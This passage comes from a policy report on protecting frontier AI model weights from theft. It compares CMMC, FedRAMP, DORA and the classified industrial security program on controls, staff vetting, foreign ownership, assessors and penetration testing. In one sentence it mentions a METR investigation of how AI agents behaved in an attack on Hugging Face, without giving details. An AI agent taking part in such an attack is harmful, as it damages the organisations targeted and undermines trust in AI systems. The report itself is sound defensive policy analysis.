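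For the highest level, the draft by Thiergart and colleagues is by far the most specific. It is also an overlay on SP 800-53, and each entry gives NIST's original wording, fills in the blanks, and adds guidance for SL5. Under SC-7(10), for instance, it specifies a physical cap on the speed of data leaving the enclaves that hold the weights, and it suggests ways to stay under the cap, such as deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted drives. According to the draft, this could make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites, which it lists as an open question. A lab couldn't use version 0.1 alone, because it leaves out the measures that are quicker to put in place.

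The draft suggests that a regulator would have to invent fewer controls than expected. SP 800-53 already contains dual authorization, physically protected cables and a ban on connecting a chosen system to a public network, but FedRAMP's baselines leave them out. A baseline for model weights could start from FedRAMP High, add perhaps a few dozen unused controls, fill in the controls' blanks with values suited to very large files, and delete the parts about recovering keys. Labs that sell to the government would already know the format. Starting from SP 800-171 would be harder, because its short list omits so much of SP 800-53.

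### Fixed lists against outcomes

With a fixed list, everybody knows what to do, but the list goes out of date. CMMC was already a version behind its own standard when the Pentagon published it. The official text of the rule on eCFR names Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, from February 2020 with updates to January 2021, but NIST had released Revision 3 five months before the rule came out. Until May 2024, when Revision 3 was released, Clause 7012 had required whichever version was current when the Pentagon invited bids, so the department issued a special deviation that month to hold contractors to Revision 2.

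Level 3 has since become outdated as well. The rule requires assessors to use NIST's *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2022), which NIST withdrew on 13 May 2026 and replaced with a new revision.

The Pentagon had a decent reason to stay with Revision 2. Revision 3 has fewer requirements, 97 instead of 110, but ComplianceForge, which sells compliance documents, counts 510 assessment objectives in it, up from 320. A machine shop that had spent two years preparing for Revision 2 would have had to start revising its work before anyone had assessed it. The delay probably didn't weaken security much, since basic measures such as access control and patching change slowly.

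Measures for protecting weights change faster. Requiring confidential computing in 2024 would have meant demanding a product that wasn't ready, but a rule that left it out would have looked negligent a few years later. FedRAMP has moved towards requiring outcomes partly for this kind of reason. Under its 2026 rules, providers largely define and justify their own security methods, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*. The newer 20x process goes further by having providers demonstrate security outcomes. In October 2026, FedRAMP added the exfiltration control to those listed as related to its indicator on restricting network traffic, according to its *Key Security Indicators* (2026).

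Outcomes are hard to assess because somebody has to decide whether the lab achieved them. "Prevent the exfiltration of information" is already an outcome, and the slow copier in the example got past it because the lab chose an easy test. An assessor can point to an item missing from a fixed list, but to dispute an outcome, the assessor has to argue with the lab's security team, which knows the system better and whose employer often pays the assessor.

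A number would make the outcome harder to dispute. A rule could require, for instance, that copying the complete weights out of the research cluster take at least ten times as long as the lab's monitoring takes to catch a tester posing as a dishonest researcher. If the lab caught the tester after 12 days, a full copy would have to take at least 120 days, so a lab with a one-terabyte model would have to cap outbound traffic at about 96 kilobytes a second. The lab could earn a higher cap by catching testers sooner. The multiple of ten is arbitrary, and a real thief might be more patient than the tester, so the agency would need to adjust the multiple with experience.

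That formula wouldn't work for the servers that answer customers, because their normal traffic is far above any such cap. For those servers, it would make more sense to specify the method by requiring hardware that lets text out but never lets anyone read the weights, as soon as such hardware is good enough to buy. Dual authorization, the register of copies and the hardened interface also belong on a fixed list, because labs can build all of them now and an inspector can see within a day whether they exist.

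## Vetted staff, cleared sites and foreign ownership

Security controls limit what people with access to model weights can do, but a lab must still decide who gets that access. CMMC, FedRAMP and DORA give little guidance on that decision. CMMC Level 2 requires a company to screen people before they handle controlled unclassified information, but it doesn't specify what to look for. It also doesn't limit who may own the company, and FedRAMP and DORA don't bar foreign owners either. CMMC is stricter with its outside assessors, who need a government background check and whose firms must pass a foreign-ownership review.

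A 1993 executive order established the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), a separate US regime for companies that hold classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, runs it for the department and 35 other agencies. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities.

### Clearing a company and its staff

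A company can apply to join the program only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it and shows that the company needs classified information for particular work. Under the program's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), that work can fall under a licence, grant or other agreement as well as an ordinary contract, so an agency could sponsor a lab without buying anything from it.

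DCSA then decides whether to grant a facility clearance, which depends as much on the company and its leaders as on the building. The company must be organized under US law and located in the United States. Its top manager, its security officer and the official who runs its insider-threat program all need personal clearances.

Other employees need clearances only if their work requires access to classified information. Each applicant fills in a long questionnaire about foreign contacts, finances and past conduct. Investigators check the answers, and government officials decide whether to grant the clearance. A cleared employee must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know" before seeing a particular document. In 2025, a Top Secret case took an average of roughly eight months, although some people could start earlier on an interim clearance. Only US citizens can hold a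 full clearance. A non-citizen with rare and urgently needed skills can get a limited authorization, but never for Top Secret information.

If the company will keep classified material on its own premises, DCSA must also approve the storage. Small items go into approved safes or vaults. Larger ones can go in a "closed area", which a data hall full of servers could presumably become. But about 8,000 cleared facilities, well over half of the total, hold no classified material, because their employees use it at government sites or other contractors' premises. A lab could therefore have a facility clearance without a government inspector ever having seen the cluster that stores its weights.

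Once cleared, a company must run an insider-threat program, which looks for signs that an employee with legitimate access might misuse it, knowingly or not. The company must also report suspicious approaches from outsiders, as well as damaging information about cleared employees and their foreign travel. None of CMMC's 110 requirements gives the government a comparable view of a contractor's staff.

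### Foreign owners

An applicant must disclose its foreign ties on a standard form, including foreign shareholders with 5% or more, foreign directors, and foreign debts. It must also report whether it earned at least 5% of its income from a single foreign source, or 30% from foreign sources in total. These ties don't disqualify the applicant, but DCSA will look into whether a foreign interest could influence its management in ways that put classified information at risk. If so, the applicant and DCSA must agree on a way to reduce the risk.

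| Foreign owner's position | Usual arrangement | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot elect a director | Board resolution | The board acknowledges the stake and commits to keeping the owner away from classified information |
| Can elect a director but does not control the company | Security control agreement | The owner keeps its seat, while cleared US citizens on the board oversee security |
| Controls the company | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a voice in the business, but the most sensitive information generally requires extra government approval |
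| Controls the company, which needs the most sensitive information | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens vote the owner's shares and run the company largely independently |

This is the most reusable part of the program because it lets a company keep foreign investors while denying them access to classified information. A rule on model weights could use the same four steps, restricting access to the weights instead.

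### Government inspectors and counterintelligence

DCSA's own staff inspect the facilities. Pentagon guidance calls for a review every 12 or 18 months. GAO found that DCSA completed 4,634 reviews in fiscal 2025, enough to visit about 37% of its facilities once. DCSA had 479 people for this work, 329 of them in the field, and spent $163.2 million.

The agency told its superiors in 2023 that it had the resources to carry out the required oversight for only 25% to 30% of the cleared industrial base. The most ambitious of its three proposals would have added 436 posts over several years. By September 2025, the office responsible had adopted none of the proposals, partly because it found the case for them poorly documented. DCSA officials reported finding 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year that a review was late. Government inspectors avoid the conflict of interest of being paid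 by the company they review, but a government can still fail to hire enough of them.

The findings also suggest that inspectors are more used to looking for administrative problems than technical ones. Of the 1,032 vulnerabilities open in September 2025, 58% concerned procedures, training, or decisions about who could have access, while only 11% concerned the security of information systems. DCSA has specialists who approve classified computer systems, but to inspect a frontier lab it would need more people who could test how the lab's training cluster handles a model.

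Counterintelligence support may be what labs could use soonest. DCSA collects contractors' reports of suspicious contacts, and in 2023 it reviewed thousands of incidents that probably involved foreign attempts to obtain classified information or technology. If the same supposed investor approached engineers at three labs, an agency with all three reports would see a pattern that each lab might miss on its own. The NISP rules also recognize a Homeland Security program for sharing classified information with critical infrastructure companies. A lab could receive warnings through that program without a classified contract.

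### Who pays

In the classified program, the government pays for background investigations and inspections. The contractor pays for its security officers, guards and alarms, but usually counts the cost as overhead and recovers some of it through the price of government work. DCSA spent about $13,000 per cleared facility in 2025, excluding investigations of individuals.

CMMC puts more of the work on the contractor. The Pentagon estimated that a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost about $102,000, including $31,000 for the assessor, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. The estimate assumes the company already has the required controls. Pentagon officials have described CMMC costs as "allowable", meaning a contractor can charge them to government contracts, but Akin Gump's *CMMC and the Three Cs* warns contractors not to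 rely on such a broad statement. What a company can recover depends on the size and type of the cost and on how it has accounted for similar costs before.

Even the classified program's more generous arrangement would do little for a lab, because a company spreads its overheads across all its customers. A shipyard that gets 90% of its revenue from the Navy might recover 90% of its security spending. A lab with $30 billion in revenue, $200 million of it from the Pentagon, would recover less than 1%, or $2 million if it spent $300 million on protecting its weights. CNAS (2024) pointed out that frontier labs sell mostly to private customers, whereas the government is the defense industry's main client. If the government wants to bear a real share of the cost, it will have to pay directly or provide help in kind.

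### Would the program fit a lab?

The executive order on classification applies only to information that the government owns, controls, or has had produced for it. A lab's commercial weights meet none of these conditions, so an agency can't bring them into the program just by marking them "Secret". The Atomic Energy Act goes further for nuclear weapons by restricting data about their design no matter who produces it, and Congress could pass a similar law for the most capable models.

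Classifying a model's weights would be a drastic step. Everyone with access to them would need a clearance, and every site holding them, including a cloud partner's, would need approval. Classified systems also stay off the public internet, so a lab couldn't serve millions of customers from ordinary data centers unless the law treated the model's answers differently from its weights. Existing arrangements avoid the problem by putting separate copies of commercial models on classified networks, but like FedRAMP, they protect only the government's copy. OpenAI said in February 2026 that cleared employees would be involved when the Pentagon used its models on such networks.

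Staffing would be harder still. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a finding by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A citizenship rule would exclude fewer than that, because some have since become citizens and others are Americans who studied abroad, but it would still remove many of the people who build the models. Google DeepMind also has its headquarters in London, where a US facility clearance isn't available.

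Foreign ownership looks more manageable. Japan's SoftBank held about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC co-led Anthropic's funding round in February 2026. Minority stakes like these would probably call for one of the lighter arrangements in the table. Almost any lab with customers worldwide would answer yes to the question about foreign income, but ordinary subscribers have no influence over management. A regulator adapting the form should ask about large customers and investors with special rights to information.

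### What officials and labs have done

The Trump administration has sent conflicting signals about foreign staff. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios was asked in July 2025 about recruiting the world's best AI talent, but he talked mainly about electricians and other skilled trades, according to Lawfare. He said that attracting top scientists was valuable only near the end of his answer, and he proposed no visa reform.

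In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials 120 days to develop security partnerships with willing AI companies. The assistance could include personnel vetting, threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking systems, and technical support like that given to defense contractors. A lab could get some of the classified program's benefits without a facility clearance, but it doesn't have to accept any security standard in return.

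A week later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed a blanket nationality rule on Anthropic, requiring an export licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Just Security also relays a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models at US labs, until the industry objected.

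The labs have meanwhile added their own protections. OpenAI had added fingerprint controls and restricted which employees could see or discuss sensitive projects, according to a 2025 Financial Times report cited in Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* describes OpenAI and Anthropic recruiting for counterintelligence skills. Anthropic has also added a former CIA deputy director and a former NSA cybersecurity director to its national security advisory council.

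It is unclear how far these efforts have gone. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said employees had warned for years that its controls were lax, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. One person said that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protecting itself against insiders and states. The critics are anonymous, but a reassignment that large would suggest that management also saw a serious problem.

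In October, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He pleaded not guilty in November. According to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for an AI venture. Mint's *AI national security threat* describes him as a Saudi citizen and lawful permanent resident of the United States. US export rules don't treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so a scheme that vetted only foreign persons under those rules would not have covered him. He also allegedly targeted conversations, which a scheme limited to staff who handle weights might not have covered either.

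### Vetting by access, and the objections

Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that the government should treat labs as strategic national assets because Chinese intelligence is very probably targeting them. He has also written at length about the harm excessive secrecy does, so he doesn't favor it by default. But a lab could vet its staff seriously without joining the classified program.

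Just Security proposes basing the checks on what each employee can access. Most staff would be checked only for immigration status and against government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models or run dangerous-capability tests would answer questions about regular travel to certain countries and continuing contacts and business ties there. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would undergo something close to a security clearance investigation, with continued checks afterwards.

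The hardened interface from the previous section would keep that last group small. Suppose 200 researchers at a lab can read the weight files, and 90 of them are not citizens. A citizenship rule would take all 90 off their work. If the lab puts the weights behind the interface, all 200 can continue their experiments, and perhaps 30 administrators, 12 of them non-citizens, can still move the files. The lab could vet those 12 closely, and even a strict citizenship rule would mean reassigning 12 people instead of 90.

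That is a fairly good but incomplete answer to the objection that vetting would drive talent abroad. China actively recruits researchers, and some may dislike intrusive questions enough to leave. Vetting also misses some insider threats. Edward Snowden was a US citizen with a Top Secret clearance, working for a cleared contractor, when he copied National Security Agency files in 2013. A lab should therefore still require employees who have passed every check to get a second person's approval.

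Discriminating against non-citizens is a legal problem as well as a moral one. US law generally forbids employers to prefer citizens over permanent residents unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens. A lab that invents its own nationality rule takes a similar risk, and a published federal standard based on access and conduct would give it a stronger legal basis.

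California law requires an employer that commissions certain background reports to tell the candidate what the inquiry covers and offer a copy, which could reveal what counterintelligence officers know. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive material and send the lab only a recommendation. That would protect the source, but it could leave a rejected researcher with nothing to dispute. In the classified program, contractors' employees can usually see the reasons for a refusal and ask for a hearing, and a vetting service for labs should include the same rights.

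Secrecy could also slow research, and labs may resist anything that does. The Indian Express reports that Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that with competition so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The classified program would add delays, since its contractors need approval before publishing anything about classified work. A rule that covered only weights would be much lighter, because researchers could still publish papers, discuss methods with colleagues and run experiments on the model, as long as nobody could take the file. Protecting the methods as well would mean restricting those conversations and vetting most of the research staff instead of a few dozen administrators.

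## Choosing who checks compliance

A lab that has vetted its administrators and put its weights behind a hardened interface still has to show the government that these measures work. The government can accept the lab's own assessment, let the lab hire a private assessor, send its own staff to check, or have skilled testers attack the lab to see how far they get. CMMC uses the first three methods at different levels, and DORA requires some financial firms to undergo the attack tests.

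### Self-assessment

Every three years, a company that assesses itself under CMMC Level 2 decides which of its systems are in scope, checks its own evidence against the 320 objectives, and enters its score in the Pentagon's supplier database. Under *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification*, a subpart of the DFARS purchasing rules, its CMMC status stays current only if a company official also signs an affirmation of compliance each year.

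The affirmation makes one named person answerable. The False Claims Act treats reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge, so an executive can't avoid liability by signing without consulting the engineers.

Under the official *CMMC Scoring Methodology* in the eCFR, drafts and working papers don't count as evidence, and a company that misses one objective fails the whole requirement. But a requirement that doesn't apply counts as met, and so does one with a "temporary deficiency" that the company is visibly working to fix. A company that grades itself decides whether these exceptions apply, with nobody there to dispute its decision.

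### Scoring a supplier

Level 2 assessments use the same scoring method whoever does them. The company starts with 110 points. It loses five for each unmet requirement whose absence could lead to serious exploitation of the network or theft of CUI, three where the effect would be specific and confined, and one where it would be limited or indirect. The rule lists 44 requirements that can carry a five-point deduction, 14 that carry three points and 51 that carry one. The remaining requirement, a written system security plan, has no point value because nobody can complete the assessment without it. A company that had the plan but met no other requirement would score minus 203.

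Full status requires all 110 points. A company with at least 88 points (80%) can get conditional status if it meets certain other terms. CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements* reproduces these terms. Each open gap must be worth only one point, except that a company may also have the three-point gap for encrypting its data with a product that lacks federal validation. Six requirements must be met before a company can get conditional status, including the security plan, visitor escorts and physical access logs. The company then has 180 days to close the remaining gaps, or the status expires.

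The table scores an imaginary machine shop with 60 employees that makes aircraft brackets.

| Gap | Points lost | Can it wait 180 days? |
|---|---|---|
| No scanning for known vulnerabilities | 5 | No |
| Multi-factor login only for remote users and administrators | 3 | No |
| Logs that don't show which user did what | 3 | No |
| Encryption without federal validation | 3 | Yes, by the exception |
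| Visitors without escorts | 1 | No, it is one of the six |
| Six small gaps: screens that don't lock, old accounts left open, reused passwords, clocks out of step, unmarked storage media, no notice at login | 6 | Yes |
| **Total** | **21** | |

The shop scores 89, one point above the threshold, but four of its gaps bar it from conditional status. If it fixes those four, its score rises to 101 and it can compete for contracts while it works on the other seven.

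The total score is a poor guide to which companies can get a conditional status. A company with 22 one-point gaps scores 88 and can get one if the rules let it fix all of those gaps later. A company whose only gap is vulnerability scanning scores 105 but can't, because that gap can't be deferred. A regulator writing a rule for model weights should therefore copy the list of gaps that can't be deferred, and could drop the points. For example, a lab that lets researchers copy the weights file directly shouldn't be able to offset that by synchronizing its clocks.

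Level 3 scoring is already simpler. Each of its 24 extra requirements is worth one point, and a company needs 20 points for a conditional status. Seven of the requirements, including the round-the-clock security operations center, must be met before the company can get that status.

At CMMC Level 2, a C3PAO must return to check the repairs made by a company it assessed, but a company that assessed itself checks its own repairs.

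### What happened when the government rechecked

Before CMMC, the Pentagon relied on contractors' own representations and had DIBCAC verify some of them, according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). DIBCAC's slides (2020) sort assessments by the confidence they give. A company does a "basic" assessment itself. In a "medium" assessment, government staff review the company's documents, and in a "high" one they also verify that the controls work. The Defense Logistics Agency's supplier guide, *Cybersecurity Resources*, tells suppliers to be ready to admit government assessors for these higher-level assessments.

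John Ellis of the Defense Contract Management Agency, which runs DIBCAC, said that only 25% of the companies the agency had assessed over the previous few years complied with NIST SP 800-171. PubKGroup, which reported his remarks, gives no sample size.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) covers five audits of 29 contractors. In all five, contracting officials had no process for verifying that contractors met the requirements the auditors examined. Four of the audits found contractors that didn't enforce multi-factor login or strong passwords, and four found contractors that were slow to identify or fix known vulnerabilities. One audit, which assessed two contractors, concerned the Pentagon's AI data and technology. GAO traces CMMC to the 2019 audit in this series, which covered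 10 contractors.

The auditors also helped with fraud investigations of five more contractors, and all five had the same problem with vulnerabilities. Those five were already under suspicion, so their results are weak evidence about the average supplier. The other 29 contractors weren't a random sample either. The summary also gives the number of audits in which a weakness appeared, not the number of contractors that had it.

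More importantly, these figures measure poor compliance, not false reporting. A company that honestly posts a score of 40 is also non-compliant. Some companies do overstate their scores. LOGZONE, which settled a False Claims Act case in June 2026, had given itself a perfect 110, according to the security vendor Kiteworks. But neither DIBCAC's figure nor the audits establish how common overstatement is.

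Surveys by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, suggest that many contractors have been confident in their readiness despite low scores. In 2024, 94% reported high confidence in their self-assessed readiness, according to Cybersecurity Dive, while the average score was minus 12, according to MeriTalk. In the latest survey, the average has risen to plus 51, but the share with high confidence has fallen to 65%. Contractors may have done two years of real work and learned how hard the requirements are. They may also have graded themselves more generously as contracts began to depend on the result. Outside assessments could have distinguished between these explanations, but the Pentagon's suspension has removed the requirement for them. Mondaq reports that "select government-led assessments" continue.

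The evidence is strong enough to reject self-assessment as the only check on a lab. It shows less clearly whether companies mostly lie, misread the requirements or haven't finished the work, and a regulator would treat each differently.

### Private assessors and the people who approve them

A company that needs a certificate hires a C3PAO, whose certified assessors examine the company's documents, interview its staff and test its systems against the same 320 objectives. A certified assessor from outside the team then reviews the report. The C3PAO sends the Pentagon the results along with a hash of each piece of evidence, according to CustomsMobile. A hash is a short digital fingerprint, so an investigator could later tell whether the company had altered a file. The company can appeal a finding, first to the C3PAO and then to the Cyber AB, the non-profit that authorizes C3PAOs.

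Cloud providers choose and pay the third-party assessment organizations (3PAOs) that assess them for FedRAMP, just as defense contractors choose and pay their CMMC assessors. An assessor that fails too many clients may worry about losing them to a more lenient competitor.

The Cyber AB, which authorizes the assessment firms, has a similar problem. It has worked for the Pentagon under a no-cost contract since November 2020 and charges application and activation fees to the firms it authorizes. Until recently, its subsidiary also trained and certified individual assessors. GAO reports that the Cyber AB announced in December 2025 that it was handing that role to ISACA, a professional association. This sensibly separates authorizing firms from training and certifying assessors.

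A firm must meet 12 requirements to become a C3PAO, including having insurance and an appeals process and meeting every requirement of a Level 2 assessment by DIBCAC. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations to Perform Cybersecurity* (2025) examined the files of 11 of the 48 C3PAOs authorized by September 2023. Two files lacked a signed agreement and code of conduct, which the Cyber AB's chief executive thought might have been lost in a change of computer systems. For four firms, nobody had verified that the quality control lead was certified.

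The Cyber AB had not properly confirmed that any of the 11 firms had the required staff. When a firm said that its assessor or quality control lead was an employee, the Cyber AB asked for the person's business email address and checked that it matched the firm's usual format. The auditors pointed out that an address can keep working after the person has left the firm.

The auditors blamed the Pentagon's lack of a quality assurance process. Officials answered that they relied on an international standard for accreditation bodies, but the contract gave the Cyber AB until at least December 2026 to comply with it. The officials also promised to reauthorize every C3PAO before CMMC assessments began and to verify the qualifications of each one's quality reviewer. Five of the ten recommendations were still unresolved when the audit came out in January 2025.

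These are failures of record-keeping and supervision, and the audit didn't examine whether any C3PAO had passed a company that should have failed. Still, an accreditation body that checks employment by looking at email addresses would do little to stop a foreign agency from getting one of its people into a lab as an assessor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Normally, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Pollution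 is easier to measure than computer security, and the researchers changed several things at once. But the study is some of the best evidence that auditors' honesty depends on how they get their work, and a regulator could copy the method.

### The case for private assessors

A private assessor with a conflict of interest may still be better than no assessor, which is often the realistic alternative. According to GAO, the Cyber AB had authorized 92 C3PAOs by December 2025, and there were 633 certified assessors. The Pentagon didn't have to recruit them or pay their salaries. They were still too few for the program, but a government agency would have struggled to hire as many. The agency that inspects classified contractors, discussed in the previous section, asked for more staff and didn't get them.

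Private firms also risk losing their authorization from the Cyber AB if they break the code of conduct, and the Pentagon can see their reports.

Fairness is another argument for outside checks. Fletcher, a speaker at the event where Ellis gave his 25% figure, said that self-attestation can put companies that spend money on real security at a disadvantage against those that merely claim to have it. Even an imperfect outside check makes it harder to get away with a false claim.

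### Government assessors

DIBCAC assesses companies at Level 3 and is the only body that may assess the C3PAOs, according to DCMA, its parent agency. Its assessors don't depend on the companies they assess for future work. DORA's joint examination teams are independent in the same way, because suppliers pay their fees to the authorities and have no say in who examines them.

Public employees can still get things wrong. The 2025 audit by the DoD Office of Inspector General also followed DIBCAC through its assessments of three would-be C3PAOs. The auditors agreed with 328 of its 330 findings. Both disputed findings concerned a requirement to disable accounts after a set period of inactivity. One firm had set no period, but DIBCAC passed it because it had only two employees. The other had a 90-day limit that didn't cover shared accounts, but DIBCAC passed it because it thought the rules prohibited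 shared accounts anyway. A candidate fails if it misses one requirement, so on the auditors' reading two of the three firms should have failed.

DIBCAC's leniency towards the two-person firm seems reasonable, since neither owner was likely to overlook the other's departure. But the case shows that competent assessors can reach opposite results from the same facts when a single finding decides the outcome. DIBCAC has said that a separate official will review a sample of its assessments, and any body that inspects labs should adopt the same practice.

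### Attack simulation

Assessors of all three kinds mostly check whether a control exists and works as described. DORA also requires financial firms chosen by supervisors to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers try to find out whether an attacker could get in despite the controls.

A small control team at the firm organizes the test without telling the firm's defenders. An outside intelligence company studies who might attack the firm and what methods they would use. The European Commission's 2025 technical standard requires testers to use those methods against the live systems for at least 12 weeks. If the testers get stuck, the control team can help them, for example with a working login, so that the firm also learns what would happen after a break-in. Afterwards the testers and defenders go through the attack together, and the firm writes a plan to fix the weaknesses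 the testers found.

At the end, the authority issues an attestation, which confirms that the firm conducted the test properly and lets supervisors in other countries rely on it. A firm that does badly but agrees to fix the faults can still receive an attestation.

Under DORA, financial firms may use their own employees as testers, but every third test must use outsiders, and the euro area's most significant banks must always use them. When a test includes a technology supplier with many customers, the supplier can arrange one pooled test for several financial firms. Pooled testing would suit a cloud company that holds model weights for more than one lab.

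This kind of test could have exposed the weakness that let the researcher in the earlier example copy a model over 60 days. A tester playing the researcher would have chosen the same slow method, and 12 weeks is long enough to finish copying the model.

The test can't reproduce everything a foreign intelligence agency might do. Testers have to obey the law and have only 12 weeks, so they can't blackmail an engineer or spend five years placing a recruit on the staff. If good testers fail to reach the weights, that is decent evidence that the lab meets SL3 on RAND's scale, and perhaps some of SL4, but very little evidence that it meets SL5.

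### Checking a handful of labs

The table compares the four methods as CMMC and DORA use them, with the weakness that would matter most at a lab.

| Method | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Main weakness at a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The company | The company | Nobody disputes the lab's reading of the rule |
| Private assessor | The company | The company | The assessor needs the lab's business |
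| Government staff | The government | The Pentagon for DIBCAC; suppliers' fees under DORA | Few officials know how a training cluster works |
| Attack simulation | The firm, under DORA's rules | The firm | It covers only the methods the testers try |

The Pentagon relies on roughly 200,000 private companies, according to GAO, so the number of CMMC assessors is a constant worry. Only six companies signed the White House Accord. A permanent team of ten for each would take 60 people, less than a tenth of the assessors certified under CMMC. The difficulty would be finding people who understand both AI infrastructure and foreign intelligence methods, can pass a serious background check, and will turn down a lab's salary. A CMMC certificate is little help in identifying them, because it shows that someone can apply the 110 requirements, which leave out most of the measures designed to protect model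 weights.

Having so few labs makes the conflict of interest worse. A C3PAO with 60 clients loses less than 2% of them when a dissatisfied one leaves, but a specialist firm that works for all six labs would lose 17%, and each lab would know it. If a regulator used private assessors for labs, it should choose the firm and pay it from a fee on the labs, as in Gujarat. It should also rotate the firms, although with so few qualified people that might mean alternating between two teams.

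The assessors would be a security risk themselves. Anyone who has studied a lab's defenses closely enough to judge them knows where they are weak, and a team that visits all six labs would know the weak points of the whole industry. The regulator should require assessors to work on the lab's premises, use the lab's machines, and leave their notes there. Assessors would also need the same vetting as the lab's own administrators.

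Testers don't need access to the weights. The lab could create a decoy, a file of random numbers the same size as the model, and give it the same storage, permissions and monitoring. Testers would then try to steal the decoy. If they succeeded, the lab would learn that its real model was exposed, and would have lost only random numbers. An assessor would have to confirm that both files are protected in the same way, since a lab could be tempted to protect the decoy better.

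No single method of checking compliance is enough. An annual affirmation costs almost nothing and gives prosecutors someone to question, so there is little reason to leave it out. Government staff could check the fixed items, such as the register of copies and second-person approval, and hire private testers for the attack simulation. Public employees would then decide whether a lab complies, using skills found mostly in private companies.

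### What labs already allow

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed third-party evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

An evaluator who works inside a lab all year can notice things that one who visits every three years would miss, such as a rule that engineers routinely ignore before a deadline. But daily contact could also make the evaluator sympathetic to the people being evaluated. The pledges will help protect weights only if the evaluators' job includes security and the lab can't remove them for reporting bad news. Testing whether a model is dangerous takes different skills from testing whether someone can steal it. Both pledges are also voluntary, like the White House Accord.

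Labs publish little outside scrutiny of their security. Anthropic and OpenAI have commissioned SOC 2 audits, which business customers commonly request from software suppliers. An accounting firm tests whether the controls a company describes meet general criteria for protecting customers' data. The full reports usually go only to customers who agree to keep them confidential, and the criteria don't specify which attackers the controls must stop, so a clean report doesn't show which RAND level a lab meets. METR's public investigation of the Hugging Face attack revealed much more, but it examined how the agents behaved in one incident. A lab could publish who tested its weight security, for how long and against which attackers, without disclosing specific vulnerabilities.

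State laws will create more work for AI auditors, including the audits that Illinois requires from 2028. The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would require auditors to enroll with a state agency and pay a fee before they carry out audits required by state law. It would also give the public a way to report misconduct. Enrollment would make auditors easier to identify, but it isn't accreditation, because an auditor could enroll without knowing anything about protecting a training cluster.

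A registry for auditors of weight security should adopt the CMMC rule that assessors must first pass the assessment they give to others. An auditing firm's files on a lab would show a thief where the lab's security is weak, and the firm's network may be much easier to break into than the lab's.

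## FedRAMP's authorization times, costs and 20x reform

After a cloud company passes an outside assessment, it still needs to pass the government's final FedRAMP review, which in late 2024 could take more than a year. Similar delays would cause problems in a security regime for AI labs, which release new models every few months, because a lab might replace a system before it was approved. FedRAMP has spent the past two years trying to get faster. It first cleared its queue, then began replacing the review with a process called 20x.

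### The traditional path

The older path is called Rev5, after the fifth revision of NIST SP 800-53, and has six steps:

1. The provider finds a sponsor, an agency that wants the service enough to be the first to review it.
2. The provider writes a system security plan, which describes how it meets each control in its baseline.
3. A 3PAO tests the controls and reports the weaknesses it finds.
4. The sponsoring agency reads the results, and one of its officials decides whether to accept the risk and authorize the service for that agency.
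5. FedRAMP reviews the package and lists the service on its public marketplace, so that other agencies can reuse the work.
6. Each month, the provider scans for vulnerabilities and updates its agency customers on the weaknesses it hasn't fixed.

A FedRAMP authorization package could run to thousands of pages, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026), but many companies got stuck before anyone read it. Nicole Thompson, FedRAMP's security director, said the need for an agency sponsor stopped a lot of providers because the first authorization took the sponsor so much work. Later agencies could reuse that work, so each agency did better if another one went first. A trade group complained in 2024 that many agencies struggled to sponsor even one new service a year and several sponsored none. Companies could once apply to a joint board of federal departments instead of finding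 a sponsor, but the government closed that route before it had a replacement.

Companies that found a sponsor then joined a queue. In its review of fiscal 2025, FedRAMP (2025) described the program as "in crisis" when that year began in October 2024. Nearly 90 services were waiting, and FedRAMP planned to finish 50 that year. At that rate, the last service in the queue would have waited almost two years.

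### Clearing the backlog

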